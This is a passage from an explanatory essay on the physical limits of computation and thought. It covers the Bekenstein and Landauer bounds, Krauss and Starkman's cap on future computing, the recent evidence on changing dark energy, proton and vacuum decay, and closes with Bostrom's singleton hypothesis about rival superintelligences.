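The theorem limits changes of state, but that does not necessarily limit computation. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan 2017) describes a quantum computer whose internal clock is spread over many steps of the program at once, like a broad wave moving along a line. As the wave advances, the whole computer passes through only about three orthogonal states, however many steps the program has. The number of operations per second for each joule can therefore be arbitrarily large.

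Jordan's design needs extra bits for the clock, and nobody knows whether it could withstand noise. He argues that computers still have a speed limit, but that deriving it requires two more assumptions, a maximum density of bits and a maximum speed for signals. If bits sit as close together as atoms, light takes nearly 10⁻¹⁸ seconds to pass between neighbors, so a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 10⁴³ two-bit operations per second. The figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ is best read as the limit for computers of the usual kind, in which each operation produces a clearly different state.

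### Storage

A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂N bits, so its maximum entropy determines its memory capacity. Unlike speed, memory capacity depends on volume as well as energy. Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter converted entirely into radiation in a one-liter box would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin and could store 2 × 10³¹ bits.

Radiation might not be the best possible memory, so physicists have looked for a limit that applies to any material. Jacob Bekenstein found one by asking what happens to entropy that falls into a black hole. If it vanished, that would violate the second law of thermodynamics. He proposed that a black hole has entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface that nothing inside can escape.

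Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, explains how a limit on storage follows. Someone lowers a box with energy E and radius R toward a black hole of mass M on a rope. The descending box can do work, so it adds less energy to the hole when it finally drops in. But its center can't get closer to the horizon than R without part of the box falling in. At that point the box adds an energy of

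E × Rc² / (4GM)

where G is Newton's gravitational constant. Each joule added to the hole raises its entropy by 8πGkM/(ħc³). Multiplying the two shows that the hole's entropy rises by 2πkER/(ħc). If total entropy can't fall, the box can't have contained more than that, so its memory in bits is at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

This is the Bekenstein bound. G and the black hole's mass both cancel out, which suggests that the bound is about ordinary matter and does not depend on a theory of gravity.

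Bill Unruh and Robert Wald pointed out a weakness in this argument. An object held just above a horizon experiences thermal radiation, which pushes it upward and changes the energy balance. They concluded that the second law holds even without Bekenstein's bound. According to Bousso, the dispute lasted through the 1980s and 1990s, partly because nobody had defined the entropy, energy and radius precisely.

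More recent proofs don't involve black holes. In quantum field theory, the standard theory of particles and forces, even empty space has infinite entropy in any sharply bounded region. The proofs therefore use relative entropy, which measures how easily a state can be distinguished from empty space. *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT* (Longo, 2024) proves that the relative entropy of a state confined to a region of width 2R is at most 2πR times the state's energy, in units where ħ and c equal 1. *Relative entropy for λφ⁴ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) notes that only weaker versions are known for states that are approximately confined.

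These proofs may not limit every kind of information. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) call the view that they do "folklore rather than established fact". They studied a sender who can use all of space and an accelerating receiver who can see only part of it. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound. Zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource useful for checking whether two states match, could exceed it without limit as the number of particle types grew. But when they restricted both sender and receiver, the bound held for zero-bits too. A computer that writes and reads its memory inside its own case is closer to that situation, so it probably can't use zero-bits to exceed the bound.

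A different limit applies when gravity is strong. Adding enough matter to a sphere turns it into a black hole, whose entropy depends only on its surface area. If the sphere had held more entropy than the black hole, the collapse would reduce total entropy and break the second law of thermodynamics. Bousso, in *The holographic principle* (2002), puts the resulting limit, called the holographic bound, at 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square meter of surface.

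The simplest form of the holographic bound fails inside collapsing stars and for large regions of the expanding universe. Bousso revised it to count only the entropy that light rays encounter as they leave the surface and converge. The revised version holds in every realistic case he examined, but it doesn't follow from known laws, and he warns that it "may still prove incorrect or merely accidental".

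For a one-liter sphere, with a radius of 6.2 centimeters, the estimates are very far apart:

| Contents of the sphere | Mass | Bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms, one bit per nucleus | 1 kg | 10²⁵ | Tested atomic physics |
| Hot radiation | 1 kg | 2 × 10³¹ | Standard thermodynamics |
| Anything, by the Bekenstein bound | 1 kg | 1.6 × 10⁴² | Quantum field theory, with some dispute over what counts as information |
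| A black hole, at the holographic limit | 4 × 10²⁵ kg | 7 × 10⁶⁷ | Black hole entropy, which a theory of quantum gravity would have to explain |

The black hole in the last row has seven times the mass of Earth.

### Erasure

The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is the smallest of these quantities and the easiest to test. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the first experiment to verify it. The memory was a single particle that could sit in either of two wells, and the experimenters erased the bit by driving the particle into a chosen well. Fast erasure produced more heat than the limit, but the average heat approached kT ln 2 as they erased the bit more slowly.

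A few experiments have gone below that value. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports partial erasures that used between 0.13 and 0.49 kT of energy, and complete erasures that used less energy when one well was larger than the other. Neither result breaks the second law. A partial erasure removes less than one bit of entropy, and a particle that ends up in a larger well has more room to move, which offsets some of the entropy lost.

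At today's background temperature of 2.7 kelvin, erasing a bit costs at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. The full energy of a kilogram therefore pays for

9 × 10¹⁶ / 2.6 × 10⁻²³ ≈ 3.5 × 10³⁹ erasures

At the de Sitter temperature of 2.3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the energy in one kilogram of matter is enough to erase about 4 × 10⁶⁹ bits. A one-kilogram computer running at the speed limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and erasing a bit in each operation, would use up its mass-energy in six trillionths of a second at 2.7 kelvin and in about 240 billion years at the de Sitter temperature.

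No computer could run that fast at such temperatures, because it could not get rid of the heat. A sphere radiating the Sun's entire output at 10 kelvin would need a radius about 1,500 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. In *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, Scharf and Witkowski (2023) apply the Landauer limit to hypothetical structures that capture a star's light to power computers. They suggest astronomers might notice nested structures of this kind as unusually cool sources of far-infrared light.

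### Krauss and Starkman's limit on all future computing

If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the erasure limit also caps the total computation possible over the whole future of the universe. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman first ask how much energy one civilization could ever collect. They imagine a shell of self-replicating machines spreading at nearly the speed of light. The machines convert all the matter they find into radiation and beam it back to a central computer.

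Let x be the present distance to some matter, as a fraction of the distance to the cosmic horizon. If the expansion is purely exponential, the universe has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − x) when the machines arrive, and by 1/(1 − 2x) when their beam gets home. Light loses energy in proportion to the growth of the universe during its journey, so the fraction that survives is

(1 − 2x) / (1 − x)

Matter a quarter of the way to the horizon delivers two thirds of its energy, but a beam sent from halfway to the horizon never arrives. So only the matter within half the horizon distance, an eighth of the total volume, is worth collecting.

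Krauss and Starkman then add up the energy from every distance out to x = 1/2 and obtain

E_max = Ω_m c⁵ / (128GH)

where H is the expansion rate and Ω_m, about 0.3, is matter's share of the universe's energy. This is 1/64 of the energy of all the matter now inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Dividing by the cost of erasing one bit at the de Sitter temperature gives

N = πΩ_m c⁵ / (64ħGH² ln 2) ≈ 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits

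Krauss and Starkman's calculation seems to count one effect twice. It reduces the density of distant matter by (1 − x)³ because expansion thins it out, but the volume containing that matter grows by the same factor, so the total amount of matter stays the same. Without this reduction, the energy is about three times larger. They also calculate that allowing for matter's effect on the expansion would roughly double their result, but neither correction matters much to a number with 121 digits.

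The physical assumptions matter more. The calculation assumes that dark energy never changes, that machines set out now at nearly the speed of light, and that some process can turn matter completely into energy. The machines would have to convert dark matter too, because it makes up most of the matter in Ω_m, and its composition is unknown. The calculation also assumes that processing each bit uses as much energy as Landauer's limit requires for erasing one.

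Sending all the energy to a central computer allows more computation than using it where it is collected. Distant computers would avoid losing energy in transit, but they would have to send back their results before the horizon cut them off. Using the Margolus-Levitin limit on computing speed, Krauss and Starkman find that a network of distant computers could process only about a sixth as many bits as the central computer, which has unlimited time.

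Krauss and Starkman note that their total is close to the number of operations that the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang, which Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002). Doubling a single bit about 400 times gives 10¹²⁰ bits, so they conclude that computing power can't go on doubling every 18 months for more than 600 years.

### How reversible computing avoids the cost

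Reversible computing depends on logic gates that never destroy information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so the gate destroys information. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and outputs three, leaving the first two unchanged and flipping the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Running the gate again on its outputs restores the original inputs.

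Gates like this can perform any computation, but they leave intermediate results that fill up memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to clear these results without erasing them. The computer runs the program, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backward until the memory that held the intermediate results has returned to its starting values. Each gate draws energy from a battery and returns it after the operation.

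Running the computation backward doubles the number of steps, and clearing results early to save memory means recomputing some of them later. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) notes that careful reuse of memory can keep the extra memory to a constant multiple of what an ordinary computer needs. Each step must also be slow, because fast changes produce heat even when the logic is reversible. Each answer the computer keeps uses up blank memory.

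Error correction is harder to avoid. Noise occasionally flips a bit, and correcting it moves unwanted information into a fresh blank bit, which the computer must then either store for ever or erase. Reilly and Lloyd show that if the chance of an error in each step is ε, a computation of t steps uses up at least about

t × ε log₂(1/ε)

blank bits. If ε is 10⁻¹⁵, for example, the computer uses up one blank bit every 20 trillion steps. It gets 20 trillion times more steps out of its energy than a computer that erases a bit at each one, but the number is still finite.

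Krauss and Starkman's figure is therefore a limit on erasures, and it limits operations only for computers that erase about one bit per operation. With an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, the same energy would support roughly 3 × 10¹³³ reversible operations. No known law sets a smallest possible error rate, so nobody can yet give a firm maximum for reversible operations.

Lloyd calculates that, at the highest speeds, his one-kilogram computer would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10 billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power of the Sun, through a surface the size of a large postcard.

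Today's hardware is far from these limits. In 2025, Reilly and Lloyd estimated that a 5-nanometer transistor dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, some 35,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. In 2000, Lloyd reported that existing electronic circuits with reversible logic dissipated considerably less energy than conventional ones. Quantum computers also depend on reversible logic, because erasing information mid-calculation would destroy the combinations of states they use. But they have to correct errors continually, so in practice they still need a steady supply of fresh bits.

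### Black holes as fuel and as computers

The figures above for a kilogram assume that its whole mass can become usable energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 percent of that energy. To release the rest, a civilization would have to destroy protons and neutrons, and no one has ever observed their combined number change, except when antimatter is involved. A black hole may be able to do this by swallowing protons and later releasing their energy through Hawking radiation, mostly as light and other particles. This is why Krauss and Starkman's machines might make tiny black holes. With fusion alone, the limit of 10¹²⁰ bits would fall to about 10¹¹⁸.

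Astronomers have observed many black holes but have never detected Hawking radiation from one. Most physicists still accept Hawking's calculation, which combines quantum theory and general relativity in conditions where both should be reliable. Bousso explains that string theory, a candidate theory of quantum gravity, also gives exactly the expected entropy for a few special kinds of black hole.

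The practical difficulty is that useful black holes must be tiny. A black hole's temperature in kelvin is about 10²⁶ divided by its mass in grams, so one as heavy as the Sun is colder than today's background radiation and absorbs more energy than it emits. The holes that Krauss and Starkman propose would evaporate within about 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Holes that short-lived would be so small that quantum gravity would govern their whole existence, and Hawking's calculation can't be trusted there. The calculation would be more reliable for a hole of 100,000 tonnes, which would take up to three years to evaporate, because quantum gravity would matter only at the very end. But such a hole would be thousands of times smaller than a proton, and nobody knows how to make one.

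Black holes are also the densest possible memories, because they reach both the Bekenstein and the holographic bounds. Lloyd finds that a one-kilogram black hole would nevertheless store only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, far fewer than the same mass of radiation in a liter, because the black hole would be only 3 × 10⁻²⁷ meters across. It would perform the same 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second as the one-liter computer, but a signal could cross it in about the time one bit takes to flip, so every bit could take part in every step. In the one-liter computer, each bit flips about 10 billion times while a signal crosses.

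To use such a computer, someone would encode a program in the matter that forms the black hole and then read the answer from its Hawking radiation. This works only if the radiation contains the information that fell in. Many physicists now think it does, but a full account needs a theory of quantum gravity. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and perform 10³² operations.

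Reilly and Lloyd doubt that anyone could program a black hole, even in principle. The number of operations a hole performs in its lifetime grows as the fourth power of its mass, but the number of bits it can hold grows only as the square, so larger holes have less room per operation for the entropy that errors create. A one-kilogram hole could tolerate about one error in 10¹⁵ operations, and a hole with the mass of the Sun about one in 10⁷⁶. Reading the answer could be just as hard, because black holes may scramble information so thoroughly that recovering it would be like breaking a strong code.

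## Which unsettled questions in physics could change those limits?

Krauss and Starkman's cap of about 10¹²⁰ bits holds only if dark energy is a cosmological constant. Dyson's plan for endless life requires that dark energy not be a cosmological constant, that protons never decay, and that empty space never change its properties. All three questions are unsettled, though new surveys may soon partly answer the one about dark energy.

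### Is dark energy changing?

No accepted theory predicts how w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, might change. Astronomers therefore usually fit a straight line to it:

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the universe's size relative to today, w₀ is the present value of w, and wₐ measures how different w was in the past. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

The evidence comes mainly from three kinds of measurement. Type Ia supernovae, which are exploding white dwarf stars, all reach nearly the same peak brightness, so ones that look fainter must be farther away. Sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie about 480 million light-years apart, and astronomers use that spacing to measure distances. The afterglow of the Big Bang lets them calculate that spacing and how much matter the universe contains.

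In 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which uses a telescope in Arizona, combined its map of 14 million galaxies with data on the Big Bang's afterglow and on supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey. A changing w fitted the combined data better than a cosmological constant did, by 4.2 sigma. Sigma measures how far a result lies from a theory's prediction, in units of the expected random error. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 40,000 tries. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma, or about once in 2 million, before they claim a discovery.

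The 4.2 sigma figure depended on the choice of supernovae. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other supernova collections gave 2.8 and 3.8 sigma with the same galaxy map. Several teams then revised all three collections, improving the calibration between telescopes, the correction for dust, and the estimated masses of the galaxies where the stars exploded. The 4.2 fell to 3.2 and the 3.8 to 3.4, while the 2.8 rose to 3.2.

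The three now agree, which is reassuring, but the episode also showed that the result is sensitive to small changes. The revision that lowered the highest figure by a full sigma shifted the result from those supernovae alone by less than 0.2 sigma. Each kind of measurement constrains a different combination of w₀, wₐ and the amount of matter, so a small shift in one can noticeably move the region where they all overlap.

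Later analyses have stayed close to 3 sigma. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) used the complete Dark Energy Survey, including how galaxies cluster and how their gravity bends light. They found 2.2 sigma from that survey alone and 3.0 sigma after adding DESI's map and the afterglow. Leaving out one kind of data at a time gave results from 2.3 to 3.2 sigma. The result without supernovae was 2.6 sigma, so errors in supernova calibration can't be the whole explanation. In September 2026, Camilleri and colleagues merged two of the collections into one set of 2,884 supernovae and got 3.3 or 3.1 sigma, depending on the statistical method.

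However, *DDELenS* (2026) notes that the case for changing dark energy weakened or disappeared when other researchers added detailed clustering data from an older galaxy survey, even with supernova data included. The DESI team estimates a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fluke, but the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou says in Schilling (2026), *Dark energy could be fading*, that he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong.

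### A verdict of "Not Proven"

The cosmologists Ofer Lahav and Paul Shah, who both belong to the DESI and Dark Energy Survey teams, reviewed the dispute in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, published in September 2026. ΛCDM is the standard model of cosmology, with a cosmological constant (Λ) and cold dark matter. Lahav and Shah (2026) find the case against the constant "Not Proven", an old verdict from Scottish law.

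Dark energy may be changing, because a cosmological constant can fit each kind of data separately but not all of them together. Compared with distances predicted from the afterglow, DESI's distant galaxies are about 2 percent too close, and nearby supernovae are about 2 percent too far away. A constant also conflicts with measurements of neutrinos, very light particles that fill the universe. If dark energy is constant, the latest data imply that the masses of the three kinds of neutrino add up to less than 0.048 electronvolts, but laboratory experiments put the total at 0.058 or more. If dark energy can change, the cosmological limit rises to 0.129, which removes the conflict.

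Lahav and Shah defend the constant by noting that astronomers who assume an unchanging w get about −0.97, close to the constant's value of −1. That would be an odd coincidence if w had been changing. The best-fitting line also puts w below −1 in the past, which would mean that dark energy grew denser as space expanded, peaked about 4 billion years ago, and has declined since. The simplest models of a changing field can't produce that increase in density.

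A modest error in one measurement could also make the cosmological constant the better explanation. Gas that the first stars ionized scattered some of the Big Bang's afterglow on its way to us, and the Planck satellite's data may somewhat understate how much. Some estimates that leave out Planck's key data give a higher value.

Lahav and Shah cite a calculation that converts 3.2 sigma into odds of about 5 to 1 in favor of changing dark energy, if both hypotheses were equally likely to begin with. Someone who initially gave changing dark energy a 10 percent chance should now give it about 36 percent. At 5 sigma the odds would probably exceed 1,000 to 1, and initial opinions would matter much less.

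### What fading dark energy would do to the limits

Lahav and Shah plot the future of a universe with w₀ = −0.75 and wₐ = −0.85, values close to several of the recent fits. They say that matter dominates again about 6 billion years from now and that the expansion rate resumes its decline toward zero. But their formula implies that what happens at about that time is that the expansion stops accelerating. Dark energy would still outweigh matter until the universe was nearly four times its present size, more than 50 billion years from now, but its pressure would no longer be negative enough to speed up the expansion.

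A universe like this has no permanent cosmic horizon, so once matter dominates the expansion, a signal sent now will eventually reach any galaxy. The amount of matter travelers can reach grows roughly in proportion to time. Such a universe also has no minimum temperature, because the horizon's temperature falls toward zero with the expansion rate. The background radiation cools faster than Dyson's hibernation plan requires. Krauss and Starkman's limit of 10¹²⁰ bits would no longer apply.

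Their other objections would still apply. If they are right that the growing structures in such a universe end up as black holes, a civilization could reach more and more matter but use only a finite amount of it. It would also still need a reliable alarm clock and a way to store its memories.

The straight-line formula is also a poor guide to the distant future. Astronomers chose it to summarize about 11 billion years of past expansion. If extended into the future, it makes w rise without limit, which no one expects of a real field. The limits on thought depend most on how much dark energy remains when it stops changing.

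If dark energy fades to one millionth of its present density and then stays constant, the final horizon temperature would be 1,000 times lower than in the standard forecast, because the expansion rate is proportional to the square root of that density. Each joule could then power 1,000 times more thought, but the total would still be finite. The temperature floor vanishes completely only if dark energy fades to exactly zero. Even 5 sigma evidence that dark energy is changing today would not show whether it will do so.

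### A universe that collapses

The remaining energy could also be negative. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) models dark energy as a negative cosmological constant plus the field of an axion, a hypothetical particle some 10³⁸ times lighter than an electron. The field starts near the top of an energy hill, and the rapid expansion of the early universe acts as friction that holds it there. While the field is held in place, the two parts together behave like an ordinary cosmological constant. As the expansion slows, the field begins to roll downhill and w rises above −1.

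In units of the universe's present total energy density, Luu and colleagues' best fit has an axion energy of 2.33 and a cosmological constant of −1.61. Adding 0.28 for matter brings the total to 1. The expansion rate follows from

H² = H₀² (matter + axion energy − 1.61)

As space expands, matter thins out and the axion field loses energy, but the last term never changes. When the first two together have fallen to 1.61, about 11 billion years from now, the expansion stops and then reverses. The universe is then 1.69 times its present size. It collapses to enormous density in a Big Crunch about 20 billion years from now.

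That date is much less certain than it looks. Using the average of the values that fit the data, rather than the single best fit, moves the crunch back by 7 billion years. Luu and colleagues acknowledge that a cosmological constant of zero also fits the data, in which case the universe never collapses. They also used data from before the supernova recalibration and fixed the axion's decay constant at one value.

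In *Axion quintessence with a negative cosmological constant*, Pookkillath, Shiu and Tsujikawa (2026) let the decay constant vary and compared versions of the model with and without the negative term. The evidence ratio was 0.62 or 1.65, depending on how they counted unphysical cases, where 1 means that neither version does better. They concluded that the evidence for a negative cosmological constant is not compelling. Lahav and Shah likewise find that the data favor neither of the recollapsing universes they consider, and they expect expansion to continue forever unless new physics emerges.

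A crunch would greatly lower the limits on thought. In the universe Luu and colleagues describe, the background radiation would never be colder than about 1.6 kelvin, its temperature when the universe is largest, so a joule could erase at most 1.7 times as many bits as it can today. Under the standard forecast, a civilization that waited could erase some 10³⁰ times as many bits per joule as it can today. Even with all the energy in Krauss and Starkman's calculation, a civilization facing the crunch could erase only about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits.

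The physicist Frank Tipler has argued the opposite. He proposed that life could steer a collapsing universe so that it shrank unevenly, which would create temperature differences to power engines. With unlimited power and ever faster thinking, life could have infinitely many thoughts in a finite time. This would require control over the whole universe at densities where quantum gravity dominates, so we can't tell from known physics whether it is possible.

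### If protons decay

Many theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons eventually decay. The strictest tests come from Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water beneath a mountain in Japan. Its light detectors would record distinctive rings of light if a proton decayed into a positron and a neutral pion.

A tank this size contains so many protons that it can test lifetimes far longer than the age of the universe. By 2020, the experiment had accumulated about 1.5 × 10³⁵ proton-years of data (the number of protons multiplied by the years of observation). Its team found no decays of this type. After allowing for decays that the detectors would miss, they concluded that the proton's lifetime for this kind of decay is at least 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. Some early unified theories predicted lifetimes thousands of times shorter.

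Super-Kamiokande's successor, Hyper-Kamiokande, should start around 2028 with about eight times as much usable water. Over one or two decades, it should be able to detect proton decay if the proton's lifetime is up to about 10³⁵ years. But if protons last 10³⁷ years, as in the standard forecast, only about one would decay in the detector every 160 years, so finding no decays wouldn't show that protons are stable.

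If protons and neutrons had a lifetime of 10³⁷ years, a kilogram of ordinary matter would lose one about every 17 billion years. Each loss would release about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, enough to erase 7 × 10⁴² bits at the de Sitter temperature. For a mind adapted to that cold, a single decay would be a huge burst of heat, and it would also damage the memory around it. A white dwarf as heavy as the Sun would glow with a few hundred watts, less than a toaster uses, as its matter decayed. After about 130 lifetimes, or a little over 10³⁹ years, it would probably have no protons or neutrons left.

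Proton decay would eventually destroy anyone made of atoms. By the year 10³⁷, a civilization following Dyson's schedule would have had as many thoughts as it could have in about 3 × 10¹⁷ years at today's speed. To survive longer, it would have to store its energy in some other form and rebuild its minds from particles that don't decay, such as electrons. Large black holes could store energy for up to 10¹⁰⁰ years, but nobody has shown how to build a thinking machine without atomic nuclei. Falcke and colleagues argue that all dense objects would evaporate even if protons were stable.

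Proton decay could also benefit a civilization. If a single proton can decay, no law of nature protects the total number of protons and neutrons, and a civilization might find a way to speed up the process and release far more energy than fusion, which converts only 0.7 percent of hydrogen's mass. In the early 1980s, Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, could trigger proton decay without being used up. A supply of them could in principle raise the usable energy of ordinary matter more than a hundredfold. Astronomers and physicists have searched for monopoles for decades without finding any.

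### Could empty space itself decay?

The properties of empty space depend on fields such as the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. A field can remain in one state even though a lower-energy state exists, because an energy barrier separates the two. Quantum theory allows a small region of space to tunnel through the barrier and form a bubble of lower-energy space with different properties, a process called vacuum decay.

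Whether the bubble survives depends on its size. Let σ be the energy of each unit area of its wall, and ε the energy released by each unit volume that it converts. Ignoring gravity, a bubble of radius R has a total energy of

E = 4πσR² − (4/3)πεR³

A very small bubble's wall takes more energy to form than its interior releases. Tunneling conserves energy, so the bubble has to appear with zero total energy, which means a radius of 3σ/ε. Beyond that size, growth releases more energy than the larger wall requires. The wall accelerates to nearly the speed of light, and anyone in its path would have almost no warning.

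In 1977, Sidney Coleman showed that the expected wait for a bubble grows exponentially with σ⁴/ε³, where σ is the energy per unit area of the bubble's wall and ε is the difference in energy density between the space outside and inside it. Doubling σ makes the exponent 16 times larger, so small changes in the assumptions produce huge changes in the expected lifetime of empty space.

The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that the Higgs field could drop to a lower-energy state. Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz calculated in 2017 that our vacuum should last about 10¹³⁹ years before decaying, and were 95 percent confident that it will last more than 10⁵⁸ years. Their calculation assumes that no undiscovered particles affect the Higgs field at very high energies. If the top quark is slightly lighter than measured, the vacuum could be completely stable.

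If the estimate of 10¹³⁹ years is right, vacuum decay doesn't affect anything in the standard forecast, because the largest black holes will have evaporated long before then. But Dyson's plan would fail, because it requires infinite time and a bubble would eventually arrive. Anyone living on a finite supply of energy might have used it up by then.

### Lowering the cosmological constant on purpose

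Adam Brown, a physicist at Stanford University and Google DeepMind, suggested in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that our distant descendants might be able to change the cosmological constant. If space can exist in other states with lower energy, a capable enough civilization could try to create a bubble of space in one of those states and live inside it.

A cosmological constant 10,000 times smaller would let each joule erase 100 times as many bits, and a constant of exactly zero would make Dyson's plan worth considering again. But the bubble could not bring back galaxies that are already beyond today's cosmic horizon, because its wall would have to travel through the old, accelerating space at less than the speed of light and could never catch up with them.

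The most serious danger is overshooting to a negative energy. In 1980, Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated that, when gravity is included, the space inside such a bubble collapses. If its energy density were negative but equal in magnitude to that of today's dark energy, an otherwise empty bubble would last about 52 billion years. If the magnitude were typical of the Higgs field, it would last about a billionth of a second.

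To avoid both collapse and failure, the civilization would have to reach a state of empty space with an energy density between zero and the present value. That range is extremely narrow, because today's dark energy density is only about 10⁻¹²³ of the Planck density, the natural unit of density in quantum gravity. String theory may allow an enormous number of states for empty space, and some would probably fall within this range. In typical models, though, the states that can be reached in one step differ from ours in energy density by far more than the width of this range. Nearly every step down would therefore lead to a deeply negative energy density and a rapid collapse.

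A suitable state would also be hard to reach. If the energy density of the new space must be at least zero, the bubble can't release more than the present density of dark energy, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per cubic meter. By the formula above, a bubble that releases so little energy can grow only if it starts out very large or has a wall with very little energy per unit area. For the starting radius to fit inside the cosmic horizon, the wall's energy would have to be less than about 3 × 10¹⁶ joules per square meter. Walls associated with the energy scale of a proton would have roughly 100,000 times more. Gravity changes the details, but a gentle reduction of the cosmological constant looks much harder to start than a catastrophic one.

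The new region might also be uninhabitable. A different state of empty space could change the masses of particles and the strengths of forces, and Coleman and De Luccia warned that chemistry as we know it would be impossible there. Travelers would have to survive a collision with the wall, or send a machine that could rebuild them from whatever the new laws allowed. Brown's proposal doesn't contradict known physics, but nobody knows of a suitable state or how to reach it. A mistake would destroy everything the wall could reach, and a civilization might threaten its rivals with vacuum decay for the same reason.

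### Baby universes

A civilization might instead try to start a separate universe. According to the theory of inflation, our universe grew from a tiny region that expanded extremely fast while its energy density stayed almost constant. The starting region could have weighed between a few grams and tens of kilograms, depending on the energy at which inflation happened. In principle, making another universe takes very little material, but the civilization would have to compress it to densities far beyond anything that exists today.

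In 1987, Edward Farhi and Alan Guth showed that under Einstein's theory of gravity, with the usual assumptions about matter, such a region would have to begin from a singularity, which nobody knows how to make. Three years later, they and Jemal Guven proposed that quantum tunneling might avoid this requirement. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* estimates that a civilization trying to trigger a new universe by gravitational collapse would need an enormous number of attempts.

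From outside, the new universe would look like a small black hole. It would expand into space of its own, and its connection to ours would soon pinch off. Its creators could not enter it, take energy from it or learn whether it contained life. The cosmologist Andrei Linde suggested in the early 1990s that they might leave a message by choosing its physical constants, but such a message could carry very little information. Baby universes could therefore increase the total amount of thought that ever exists without raising the limit for anyone in our universe.

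### When answers might come

In April 2026, Berkeley Lab (2026) announced that DESI had finished its planned map, with more than 47 million galaxies and quasars. The lab expects the first dark energy results from the full map in 2027, and DESI will keep observing through 2028. The first large set of images and catalogs from the European space telescope Euclid came out in November 2026. *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026) gives June 2027 as the planned release date for the products needed for cosmology.

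Lahav and Shah doubt that DESI's final map and the afterglow will be enough to reach 5 sigma if the central values stay where they are. They expect more from the Rubin Observatory in Chile, which, together with a follow-up survey, should observe about 100 times as many supernovae as all earlier projects combined. Three years of its data could make the measurement of w about four times as precise.

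Gravity's bending of light offers another test. *Constraining Dynamical Dark Energy with Tomographic Galaxy and CMB Weak Lensing* (2026) estimates that data as good as those expected from Rubin and the Simons Observatory, which studies the afterglow, could raise today's 3.0 sigma to about 5.2. The paper calls this estimate "illustrative and optimistic" because it leaves out observational errors and assumes that the best-fitting values won't change.

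| Open question | Limit it would move | What could settle it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Is dark energy changing now? | The cap of 10¹²⁰ bits assumes that it isn't | DESI and Euclid from 2027; Rubin supernovae around 2030; the LiteBIRD satellite, due to launch in 2032, would check how much of the afterglow was scattered |
| Will its final energy be positive, zero or negative? | Positive: a temperature floor. Zero: no floor. Negative: a Big Crunch | No planned experiment; it would take a well-tested theory of dark energy |
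| Do protons decay? | The lifetime of anything made of atoms, and perhaps the share of its energy that is usable | Hyper-Kamiokande, from about 2028, for lifetimes up to about 10³⁵ years; nothing planned for 10³⁷ |
| Is empty space stable? | The time available for any plan to live for ever | Better top quark and Higgs measurements at the upgraded Large Hadron Collider, from about 2030, would narrow the estimate |
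| Can anyone lower the cosmological constant? | The temperature floor | No known experiment |
| Can anyone create a baby universe? | None within our own universe | No known experiment |

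## Would rival superintelligences end up as one?

The physical limits on thought are the same for one mind as for a billion, so they don't determine how many independent powers there will be. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Rival superintelligences could get there peacefully if one outgrew the rest or if they agreed to merge.

### Why Bostrom expects a singleton

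Bostrom relies partly on the trend toward larger societies, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and global institutions, but that trend has not been steady. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. The online discussion *Pause at least after unipolarity* cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1950 prediction that the world would see a global war, a world government or a population collapse by 2000, none of which happened. It also cites the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who suspects that a single power seems natural partly because centralized solutions are easier to imagine.

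New technology could make a single dominant power more or less likely. Better surveillance, reliable lie detectors and methods of mind control would help a central power keep order, while cryptography would help people escape its control. A breakthrough in AI could also give one agency a decisive lead.

Bostrom also argues that a singleton may be needed because many independent powers may be unable to avoid arms races, or a race to colonize space that uses up the resources everyone wanted. Support for a singleton could grow as such problems worsen, especially after a catastrophe, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. But a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilization, with no better-run neighbor to overtake it or take in its refugees. Bostrom accepts that people who fear this might successfully resist its creation.

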